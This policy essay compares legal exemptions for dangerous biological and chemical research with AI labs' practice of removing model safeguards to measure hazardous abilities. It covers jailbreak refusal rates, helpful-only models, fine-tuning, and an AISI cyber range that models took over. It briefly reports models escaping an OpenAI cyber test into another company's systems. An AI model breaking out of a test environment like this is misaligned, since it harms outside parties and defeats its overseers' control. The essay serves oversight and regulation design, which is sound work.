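# Trusted-actor exemptions for dangerous capability research at AI labs

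## What hazardous-capability elicitation is and how an exemption for trusted actors works

A trusted-actor exemption lets named or qualified parties do something the law otherwise forbids, provided they meet certain conditions. Such exemptions allow a microbiologist to keep anthrax, or a defence chemist to make a little nerve agent to test a gas mask. AI developers do somewhat similar work. They deliberately draw out their models' most dangerous abilities to measure, for example, how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it could break into a company's network unaided. The AI field has had only a few years to work out who may do dangerous research and on what terms, compared with decades in biology and chemistry.

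Dangerous capability evaluations should measure how much closer a model moves a particular actor to a specified harmful outcome, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS. A high exam score is not enough to show this, because the same model may help a novice a good deal and a state weapons programme only a little, or the reverse. For a score to be meaningful, testers also need elicitation, which covers everything they do to bring out the most a model can do in a given field, including prompting, providing tools, removing safeguards and further training.

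### Why the safeguards come off

Developers release their models with trained refusals, monitoring, and classifiers (separate programs that screen what users type and what the model writes back). Testing a model with these safeguards in place mostly measures the safeguards. If the model refuses to write a piece of attack code, for example, the tester still doesn't know whether it could have written it.

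Better safeguards make it harder to see what a model can do, because it refuses more requests. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreak" tests, which try to trick a model out of its refusals, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may be the safer model as long as its refusals hold, but they may not. Users find new jailbreaks, anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can train the refusals away, and anyone can do the same if the developer publishes the weights.

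In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) recommend testing models both with and without safeguards for this reason. Testing without safeguards simulates an attacker who has already bypassed them, and testing with them shows how well they work. Their example is unlearning, a technique for removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model. An evaluator might conclude that such a model has no useful knowledge of biological weapons when a determined user could still recover it. They also note that a company that publishes only its results with safeguards on makes its system look less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak.

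A developer can hardly judge how strong the safeguards need to be without knowing what the model could do if they were absent. Testing without safeguards provides that information, though the resulting figure exaggerates the risk of ordinary use, because the public uses the product with its safeguards in place.

### Four grades of elicitation

Elicitation becomes more hazardous as the tester removes more protection, and the hazard also depends on what the testing creates. Most elicitation falls into four grades of hazard.

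The mildest form of elicitation is questioning the released model. The tester uses the same product as any customer and tries careful prompts, jailbreaks, extra tools, or many attempts with only the best answer kept. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier work in which single techniques, such as software that lets a model plan and act in steps, raised scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models. Still, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators cannot measure capabilities reliably this way, because guardrails hide the full extent of a model's ability and usage limits keep samples small. This kind of testing adds little danger, since anyone with an account could do the same.

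Testing with the classifiers off gives the tester more access. The developer provides a connection that skips these screening programs but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. The tester's logs then contain dangerous text that the classifiers would have stopped, so safety depends heavily on who the tester is and how well they secure the transcripts.

A helpful-only model is a version that the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use it to get help with a cyberattack. A low score from a helpful-only model is also weak evidence that a dangerous capability is absent, because the extra training that removes refusals may also reduce the model's ability. McCaslin and colleagues mention two chemical and biological tests by OpenAI in which the version with mitigations scored higher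 than the one without.

The most hazardous grade of elicitation is fine-tuning, in which the tester continues training the model on chosen material until it gets better at the harmful task. Charnock and colleagues favour giving evaluators this ability under controls, because it yields a more reliable upper bound on the model's capability than prompting does. They also warn that the training data and the methods for getting round safeguards could aid misuse if they leaked. Fine-tuning also produces a new set of weights, which may be more capable of harm than any that existed before and which someone could copy. This is where AI testing most resembles experiments that make a virus more dangerous. The comparison is open to dispute because fine-tuning may only uncover what the model had already learned, in which case the tester has not created a new danger. It may be hard to tell afterwards whether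 fine-tuning did that or added skill.

Charnock and colleagues use a different scale, which ranks access by depth. Switching off classifiers and querying a helpful-only model both count as "black-box" access, because the evaluator sees only what the model writes. Fine-tuning counts as deeper. This ranking suits a developer worried about trade secrets and stolen weights, but it doesn't measure the danger to outsiders. An evaluator who studies the inner workings of a weak model has very deep access but threatens nobody, while shallow access to a strong helpful-only model could help a criminal do harm.

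### The Zero Energy test

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a recent example of testing without safeguards. AISI is a research organisation in the British government's science department. Zero Energy is its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network built for models to attack.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. The model starts on an attacker's computer with a network connection but no login, and it has to gain administrative control of the research systems by recovering the stored, scrambled password of one administrator account. AISI gave the models that goal and no further instructions. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, this one had no weak path planted for models to find.

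Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model had first completed AISI's easier range, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, only in April. That model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

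All three OpenAI models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the gap between Sol and the two Astras reflects a difference in ability. Astra is more capable, but by OpenAI's figures it also refuses more often, so testing only with the safeguards on could easily have ranked the models in the wrong order.

The result has limits as a forecast of real attacks. Automated protection was running on the machines, but no human or AI defenders were responding, and a real security team might well have noticed an intruder at work for 15 hours. Zorz also notes that AISI had, for technical reasons, turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials, and that the network had no cloud services, which is unusual today. AISI cautions in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not describe public use, where safeguards are on. The most important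 caveat for the measurement is that a misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they did not have to break into the outer machines first.

That error was inside the range and let nothing escape. A similar error in the barrier around the range would be more serious. In July 2026, models escaped an OpenAI cyber test and broke into another company's systems. According to Constantin, AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran for four days, starting on 10 November, and used a version that was not yet public. During those days, a team outside the company was working with an unguarded model that could take over a hardened network for less than $200. Almost anyone would want that team to be competent, to have a genuine purpose and to work in a sealed test environment. Biology has rules meant to secure each of these things.

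### Four regimes for dangerous biology and chemistry

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons. A state may still hold germs and toxins, but only in types and quantities that it can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. The treaty has no inspection body.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies much the same idea to toxic chemicals. It adds declarations and inspections by a standing organisation in The Hague. Even the most lethal agents on its lists remain lawful in small amounts for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

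The US Federal Select Agent Program applies to laboratories and people rather than states. Under laws passed in 2002, nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed pathogen or toxin without a certificate of registration. The list had 68 entries in August 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), which found no other overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties.

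Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. It became controversial in 2011 over two bird flu projects. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. Borderline projects can still receive funding, but only after an independent body has confirmed that they fall outside the definition.

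### The parts of an exemption

The first part of an exemption is the rule it makes an exception to, either a general ban or a duty that binds everyone. The ban can cover an act, such as possessing a select agent, or funding, as in the gain-of-function policy. The other parts are a permitted purpose, a qualified actor, conditions on the work, a requirement to report when things go wrong, and a way to withdraw permission.

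Each of these makes up for a weakness in another. The staff of a weapons programme can also say that they are making vaccines, so the authority checks who is asking as well as the stated purpose. A trustworthy person can still run an unsafe experiment, so conditions attach to the work itself. Those conditions bind only if someone hears about breaches, and a duty to report breaches has little force unless the authority can end the permission of those who don't report them.

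The gain-of-function policy has most of these parts, even though it allows nobody to do the dangerous research itself. Researchers must attest in writing whether a proposal might meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Their institution needs a review committee of at least five members with relevant expertise. Funded researchers must follow an approved plan for limiting the risks. If the work turns out to meet the definition, they must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report this, they can lose their current funding and up to five years of eligibility for more. The purpose clause is the least clearly present. The policy makes some allowance for essential medical products and countermeasures against biological attack, but a good purpose does not by itself make dangerous gain-of-function research fundable.

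Four legal devices are easy to confuse. An exemption removes a class of people or acts from a ban, so anyone who meets its terms may go ahead. A licence is permission that a public authority gives before the work starts and can refuse, limit or withdraw. Basic registration only puts a person or institution on an official list, so the authority knows who is doing what. A safe harbour leaves the rule in place but protects anyone who has followed a stated procedure from the rule's penalties.

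A scheme's official name is a poor guide to how it works. Officials call the Select Agent Program's process registration, but it works much more like a licence because they review a laboratory's safety and security plans and can exclude people. In 2024, they denied access to 18 people (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025).

### A ban with exceptions, and no ban at all

In biology, the rules start with a ban and exempt trusted actors. No general ban stops an AI company from switching off a model's safeguards, or training the model to be more dangerous, to see what it can do, so what looks like an exemption for AI labs is mostly an absence of rules. Ordinary criminal law still covers hacking and weapons, and some developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are their own rules on which capabilities they test for and what they do when one appears.

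Existing guidance leaves the choice to the developer. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that in October 2026 US agencies published their most detailed advice yet on securing the environments where developers test models, and that this advice is voluntary. Charnock and colleagues also observe that companies often undergo outside assessments that no law requires.

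No authority currently grants permission for hazardous-capability elicitation, so none can set conditions on the work or withdraw permission for it. To give AI labs a trusted-actor exemption like the one in biology, a legislature would first have to ban hazardous elicitation in general. The ban would also cover university groups and independent safety researchers until they qualified for the exemption themselves. Tightening an existing exemption would not have this drawback.

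The contrast with biology is also weaker than the treaties suggest. US gain-of-function rules apply through federal funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that the executive order behind the current policy called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered. But the US government acknowledges that stopping all such research will require further legislation. Its policy also does not restrict purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person on its list of concern takes part. A privately funded company that works entirely on computers, like many AI labs, would normally fall outside the prohibition on both counts.

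## How the biological and chemical weapons treaties permit defensive research

Both treaties allow defensive work such as testing vaccines and gas masks, but they limit it in different ways. The Biological Weapons Convention permits or bans work based almost entirely on its purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention also considers purpose, but it sets limits in kilograms for the deadliest chemicals and has inspectors check that those limits are met.

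### A ban that depends on purpose

Article I of the biological weapons treaty contains both the ban and its exception. In the text published by NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit), only "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" can justify holding germs and toxins. Prophylactic work prevents disease, for example with vaccines, and protective work includes masks and detectors.

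The article doesn't list specific agents or set numerical limits. Whether a flask of anthrax is lawful depends on its purpose, so a vaccine laboratory may hold one that a weapons plant may not. This approach has kept the ban from going out of date, since it applies to toxins whatever their origin and would cover a pathogen that someone designs next year. Because the article refers to "types" and "quantities", the agents a government holds, and how much of them, also give outsiders some evidence of its purpose. A government could easily explain a few grams of dried spores but would struggle to explain a tonne.

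The second paragraph of Article I bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict, with no exception for protective work. Article I doesn't mention research. It bans developing an agent for weapons, but governments have never agreed on where research ends and development begins.

Each state initially judges its own programme. Other states can ask it for consultations or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 2022, Russia asked the Council to investigate its allegations about American biological work in Ukraine, and only two of the fifteen members voted for the proposal.

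### Annual reports instead of inspections

Governments spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections to the treaty. A draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), the body that ran the talks, would have required each state to declare its relevant activities to a new international organisation soon after the protocol took effect. In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol, arguing that inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The talks collapsed that year.

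In practice, the only regular check left is the reports that governments agreed in 1986 to exchange each year, known as confidence-building measures. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), the treaty's four-person office in Geneva, these reports cover topics including high-security laboratories, national biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. Review conferences have repeatedly urged all states to take part, but a government that sends nothing faces no penalty.

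Participation is rising from a low base. The office received a record 113 reports in 2024, but the treaty has 189 parties. Its chief, Daniel Feakes, told delegates in August 2025 that 35 parties had never sent one, according to the United Nations transcript *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). About 65% of that year's reports were open only to other governments. Feakes also described a survey of about 60 officials who handle their countries' reports. Only 7% regularly looked at other countries' reports, and 29% never did.

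Even a complete set of reports would not show whether states were obeying the treaty. Feakes said the reports were not designed to assess compliance, and CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) describes broad agreement that they contain too little detail to do so. Shearer, Potter and colleagues' *BWC confidence-building measures* also points to a lack of analysis of the reports and to doubts about their accuracy. A false report could therefore go unchallenged for years.

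Since 2023 a working group of the treaty's members has tried to agree on improvements, including on verification. It failed to complete its final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). At the annual meeting that followed, governments could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

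By late August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft text. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that this figure may overstate progress, because the group decides by consensus and no state has to stand by the agreed parts if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States had questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. Five days of negotiation remained, scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

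Even if the BWC Working Group succeeds, the treaty would not have inspectors soon. The *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which delegates have since revised, proposed a further group to develop verification measures and report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. In August 2026 the chair suggested looking for decisions that the 2027 conference could put into effect immediately.

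### Limits in kilograms

The Chemical Weapons Convention counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps only types and quantities that fit that purpose. Article II, in the text published by NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, permits peaceful uses such as industry, farming, medicine and research. It also permits law enforcement, work directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, and military uses that do not rely on poisoning people.

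With this definition alone, compliance with the chemical treaty would be about as hard to check as compliance with the biological one. But the chemical treaty also lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents, mustard gas and ricin. According to NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals*, one criterion for listing a chemical there is that it has little or no use for permitted purposes. The treaty rules out ordinary industrial use of Schedule 1 chemicals.

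The treaty's Verification Annex caps a state's total holdings of Schedule 1 chemicals at one tonne, a limit that WTO's *International export regulations and controls* also describes for transfers between states. Within that limit, the treaty allows production in four settings.

| Place of production | Permitted purposes | Production limit | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per state | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | The state's one-tonne total | Yes |
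| One other facility for protective work | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Ordinary laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g a year each | No |

The annex text published by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, expressly excludes protective work from the laboratory allowance. A university chemist may make 50 grams of a nerve agent to study how it acts on the body without reporting it to the international inspectorate, but has to move the work to a declared site if the purpose is to test a mask. The drafters evidently trusted small-scale medical research more than small-scale defence work, perhaps because a state running a weapons programme would call it defensive.

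In the text published by NACWC, the single small-scale facility also may not use reaction vessels larger than 100 litres or set up its production lines for continuous operation. These limits make it harder to switch the plant to mass production. An inspector can also measure a vessel much more easily than establish what its owner intends.

One tonne is small by military standards. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the treaty, so a state that stays under the ceiling cannot build a comparable arsenal. But one tonne could still kill a great many people. About 10 milligrams of the nerve agent VX on the skin can kill an adult, so even 5 kg would contain 500,000 lethal doses. The limits are therefore far better at preventing large-scale chemical warfare than at preventing murder or terrorism.

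### Making 5 kg of nerve agent to test masks

Suppose a state that has no Schedule 1 facility wants to make 5 kg of VX to test masks. It can't use the laboratory allowance, which excludes protective work and is too small for 5 kg anyway. It could build a single small-scale facility or use the one other site permitted for protective purposes, where the limit is 10 kg a year. The protective site is the simpler choice for a single batch.

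The government first has to approve the site. For work to begin on 1 January 2028, it has to send the site's location and a detailed technical description to the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), at least 180 days earlier, by 5 July 2027. It also has to reach an agreement with the OPCW on how inspectors will work at the site before production starts. By 3 October 2027, 90 days before the new year, it must declare how much it expects the site to make.

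The site can then produce the VX. The 5 kg counts towards the one-tonne national limit, along with any other Schedule 1 chemicals the state holds. Within 90 days of the end of 2028, the government reports how much the site made, used and stored, and for what purpose. OPCW inspectors check those figures on site, and also check whether the quantity is consistent with the stated need and whether anyone has diverted the material. Five kilograms might be reasonable for a large programme of mask trials, but it would be harder to justify for a laboratory that tests a dozen masks a year.

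The state must also give the OPCW information each year about its entire protective programme. The *Declarations Handbook* (2022) has a separate section for this information. If the state instead bought the VX from another member state, both governments would have to notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer, and the buyer could not pass the chemical on to a third country.

These rules depend on the state declaring the site. Any declared Schedule 1 production facility is subject to inspection (UK government, 2016), but a secret one is not on the inspectors' list. The treaty lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though states left that power unused for decades. *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories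 over chemical weapons, including the Novichok nerve agent used in England in 2018. Russia has denied responsibility for that attack. By the time it happened, the OPCW had already verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons Russia had declared.

### From governments to private persons

Treaties bind states, so each state has to pass laws that bind the people and companies within it. US criminal law copies the treaties' purpose clauses almost word for word. Section 175 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop or possess a biological agent "for use as a weapon", which it defines as any purpose other than a prophylactic, protective, "bona fide research" or other peaceful one. In 2001 Congress added a lesser crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, of possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does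 not reasonably justify. Prosecutors can prove this crime without showing that the holder meant to hurt anyone.

Section 229 does the same for chemicals. Because its definition depends on purpose, almost any poison can count as a chemical weapon. Federal prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a local crime.

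American rules on Schedule 1 chemicals are stricter than the treaty. Commerce Department regulations forbid private companies to produce them for protective purposes, which leaves that work to the government. Australian law requires a permit to operate a Schedule 1 facility, and officials can attach conditions to the permit or revoke it (Australian Government, 1994).

A government can judge the purpose of research more easily at home than in another country. At home, prosecutors can obtain emails, seize notebooks and question colleagues, and a defendant can answer in court. A government that suspects another country of running a secret weapons programme usually has to rely on satellites, informers and whatever that country chooses to publish.

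### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention, broke the treaty on a huge scale. In the early 1970s, as it was joining the treaty, it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for medicines and biotechnology. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and made vaccines and drugs, but it also developed plague, smallpox and anthrax as weapons.

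Biopreparat's civilian work was good cover for its weapons programme because both used much of the same equipment. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a bomb, and vaccine and weapons plants both need high-containment laboratories and staff who understand dangerous germs. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992.

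An accident had exposed part of the programme ten years before Pasechnik defected. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, killing at least 66 people. The facility belonged to the defence ministry rather than to Biopreparat. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site.

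The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until 1992. They interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been during the day. They reported in *Science* in 1994 that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military facility, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction on 2 April 1979. If inspectors had visited in the weeks after the outbreak, they might have found this pattern within months instead of thirteen years later.

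The Soviet case is weak evidence that Article I is badly worded, since no reading of "protective" covers a programme to fill weapons with plague. The treaty failed at verification, because a state could claim a peaceful purpose for a pharmaceutical plant and nobody outside had the means to test the claim.

### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

Three secret American projects raised a harder question because their purpose was probably defensive. The *New York Times* disclosed them on 4 September 2001, weeks after the United States rejected the verification protocol.

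In Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency had contractors build and test copies of a small Soviet germ bomb to learn how well it would work. The copies had no fuse and contained harmless substitutes for the germs. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy and used it to produce harmless bacteria similar to anthrax. The agency wanted to find out whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention. In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a genetically modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, and to test whether the American vaccine protected against it.

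Defenders of Projects Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson argue that they were legal because Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention permits protective work, and a country cannot prepare for threats it does not understand. Clear Vision and Bacchus used no dangerous germs. Jefferson needed only a small amount of a dangerous strain, to answer a specific question about a vaccine that American soldiers were receiving.

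The case against Clear Vision is the strongest. The treaty's exception for protective purposes covers germs and toxins, but not weapons and means of delivery, which are banned separately. Critics considered a working copy of a germ bomb a weapon, whatever its makers wanted to learn from it. Defenders could reply that the ban covers only devices "designed" for hostile use, and that the agency had designed an incomplete copy for a test chamber. Government lawyers disagreed about this. The text can be read either way, though the defenders' reading would let any state build germ bombs by calling them test articles.

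Jefferson is easier to defend under the treaty because it involved only a small quantity, suited to answering a clear protective question. It was also the only one of the three projects that would have created a dangerous organism. A project can therefore have a sound legal purpose and still pose the greatest risk if something escapes.

The United States had also left the projects out of its annual reports to other treaty members. If Iran or Iraq had secretly built a germ bomb and a germ factory, American officials would hardly have believed that the work was defensive. The secrecy left other governments unable to tell these projects from the early stages of a weapons programme, though it may have been necessary to avoid showing enemies where defences were weak.

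### Applying the purpose test to AI labs

An AI developer that switches off a model's safeguards to see whether it could help someone build a weapon has a protective purpose, much like Project Jefferson's. The developer is producing the threat under controlled conditions to learn whether the defences are good enough. A clause modelled on Article I would permit this work.

It would also permit much other work, because the same run that measures a capability can help train it. A cyber range such as AISI's Zero Energy automatically shows whether an attack succeeded. An evaluator needs that result to score the model, but a developer could also collect the successful attempts and train the next model on them. Both projects would use the same network and the same unguarded model, so they would look identical until someone decided how to use the transcripts.

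A company may well want to know whether its model is dangerous and also hope to sell a model that finds security flaws for defenders. The treaties handle such mixed motives poorly, as shown by Biopreparat, which made real vaccines while developing biological weapons for the Soviet Union. Any exemption based on research purposes, including the one in the EU AI Act, has a similar problem.

AI companies are still easier to examine than the Soviet Union was, because they are private bodies inside a legal system. That makes Section 175 a better comparison than the treaty itself. A regulator with the right powers could read a lab's plans and training records, and ask why it kept certain transcripts. Documents and witnesses can reveal a fair amount about a lab's purpose, which nobody can see by watching a data centre from outside. Without such powers, a purpose clause would leave each lab to judge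 itself, much as each state does under the Biological Weapons Convention.

Exemptions could depend less on motive and more on what a capability is useful for, an approach suggested by the chemical treaty's schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no permitted use. Detailed help with making a pathogen spread more easily might meet a similar standard, although some vaccine researchers would disagree. Breaking into networks would not, because security teams do it every day to find weaknesses before criminals do. A rule that suits biological tests could therefore be far too strict for cyber tests.

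### Substitutes for a quantity limit

The chemical treaty's limits in kilograms have no direct counterpart in AI. They work because the harm a nerve agent can do depends roughly on its quantity, and because making more takes raw materials, equipment and time. Neither is true of model weights. A thief can copy them without removing the original, and can then make a thousand more copies.

Germs fall somewhere between chemicals and model weights in how easily they can be copied. A single vial can seed a large fermenter, which may be one reason Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention mentions quantities but sets no figures. Growing bacteria and turning them into a weapon still takes skill and equipment, whereas copying model weights takes neither. Running a very large model, however, requires expensive computers.

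A rule could limit the number of copies of an unguarded model. This would leave fewer places to steal the model from, but it would not reduce the harm from a theft, since one copy is enough. The limit would be hard to verify because large models run on many machines at once and engineers routinely make backups. An inspector could count the copies in the company's records but could not prove that no others existed. A log of every copy and transfer would probably be more useful than a limit.

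Limiting the number of sites is more practical, and a single designated test site would be the closest equivalent to the single small-scale facility. Inspectors can visit a building, examine its network connections and check who goes in. But researchers elsewhere would have to travel or wait their turn, and a break-in could expose every dangerous model held at the site.

The rule on reaction vessels also has a possible counterpart in a cap on computing power inside the test site. A regulator could set the cap so that evaluators could run enough attempts to measure a capability but could not run thousands of unguarded copies at once. Requests for computing power would also provide some evidence of a lab's purpose. AISI needed only 12 runs to show that GPT-6.2 Astra could reliably take over the Zero Energy network, so a lab that asked for a million runs of a similar test would have to explain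 why. The cap would not limit a copy that had already left the site.

A time limit would require the lab to delete the dangerous version once testing ended. This makes most sense for models fine-tuned to be more harmful, because those weights may not exist anywhere else. It makes less sense for a version that merely lacks trained refusals, because the developer could recreate it from earlier weights it still has. Deletion also means nobody can repeat the test on the same model if another team later doubts the result or a better testing method is developed. A lab could keep one encrypted copy for that purpose, with a second organisation holding part of the key, but the dangerous version would then still exist.

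## How institutions are registered and people are vetted

Under the US select agent rules, a lab may keep anthrax only if it has a peaceful purpose and officials have approved the institution, the rooms, the work and every person who could access the anthrax. These rules come closer than either treaty to a working trusted-actor exemption, because officials decide in advance who counts as trusted.

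### Registering an anthrax laboratory

A private university that needs live anthrax bacteria to test a new vaccine must have a certificate of registration, because anthrax is a select agent. Anthrax infects livestock as well as people, so both the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service regulate it. The university applies to one of them. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, contains the health rules in *Select Agents and Toxins* and the parallel rules for plant diseases in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*.

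Anthrax also belongs to Tier 1, the group of agents that officials think pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 230 institutions were registered at the end of 2024, 119 of them for Tier 1 agents. Universities and colleges made up 36% of the total and companies 17%.

The application lists the rooms, the agents and the people, and describes the research. The FBI checks the university and anyone who manages its select agent work. Government agencies and public universities are exempt from the check on the institution, but the FBI still checks their staff. The certificate covers one site, specific agents and specific activities, for up to three years. If the university later wants to use another room, work with another agent, such as plague, or change its research aims, officials must first approve an amendment. They approved 960 amendments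 in 2024, more than half of them changes to the description of work already under way.

The university must also name a responsible official with the authority to enforce the rules. This person must be physically present at the site and make sure someone inspects every registered room at least once a year. If the official leaves, the laboratory must tell the government immediately, and it can continue only with an approved replacement.

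Institutions must have written plans for security, biosafety and incident response, and staff must rehearse them every year. For a Tier 1 agent such as anthrax, the security plan must include at least three barriers between an intruder and the agent. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, unless the barriers can delay an intruder until they arrive.

Government inspectors visit the university before it gets its certificate and before each renewal, and they can visit unannounced in between. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024. In 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2026), they issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within the target of 30 working days. Twenty were late, 19 of them because a 43-day lapse in government funding had cut back the programme's work. That delay did little harm in biology, but a similar one could matter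 more in AI, where a leading developer can release more than one model in 43 days.

Registering a new laboratory can take years. Officials approved seven new registrations in 2024, but only one of those laboratories had applied that year, and another had applied in 2019. Applicants may account for some of the delay, since a secure laboratory takes time to build.

### Checking the people

Nobody may have access to a select agent without federal approval. Under the eCFR, anyone able to gain possession of the agent has access, even if they never touch it. Cleaners and repair workers without approval need an approved escort wherever they might reach it.

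The Federal Select Agent Program describes the FBI's security risk assessment as an electronic records check, so it is less thorough than its name suggests. It looks for facts that bar a person by law, such as a serious criminal conviction. Officials can also refuse someone whom police or intelligence agencies reasonably suspect of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. An approval lasts up to three years.

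The programme had 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024. That year it granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused the 18 people mentioned earlier. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment and one had a formal finding of mental incapacity. Four appealed, and none succeeded.

That is about one refusal for every 230 approvals. Refusals may be rare because the check deters people who know they would fail it, because employers screen them out first, or because the check is weak and catches only people with a damaging record. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations or show how many dangerous people have passed.

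The checks become stricter for more dangerous agents:

| Material | Check on each person | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Any select agent | Records check, renewed at least every three years | FBI |
| Tier 1 agents | Records check, plus an assessment of suitability before access and continuing afterwards | FBI and the laboratory |
| Smallpox virus | All of the above, plus a Top Secret clearance for unescorted access | FBI, the laboratory and the government's clearance system |

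Apart from a clearance, the suitability assessment is the only one of these checks that could detect a change in a person. Staff must report incidents or conditions that could make it unsafe for them or a colleague to work with the agent. But the regulations only require the laboratory to have procedures for this, and don't set a standard of suitability. A laboratory that depends on a senior scientist's grants also has a reason to be lenient with that scientist.

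### Exemptions for hospitals and weakened strains

A hospital can come to hold a Tier 1 agent by accident, for example when it finds anthrax in a patient's blood. It is exempt from registration if it reports the finding immediately, keeps the sample secure, and either destroys it or transfers it to a registered laboratory within seven days. In 2024, laboratories submitted 1,484 reports of select agents found in samples. Unregistered laboratories accounted for 23% of the reports to CDC and 44% of those to the Agriculture Department.

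Other exemptions depend on how dangerous the material is. A researcher may hold up to a gram of ricin or a milligram of botulinum toxin without registering. The supplier must record the buyer's identity and the legitimate need the buyer claims, so below these limits the supplier applies a purpose test. Officials can also exclude a weakened strain if a laboratory shows that it poses no severe threat. If anyone restores the strain's virulence, the rules apply again. The programme received one new request of this kind in 2024, for a weakened African swine fever virus, and denied it.

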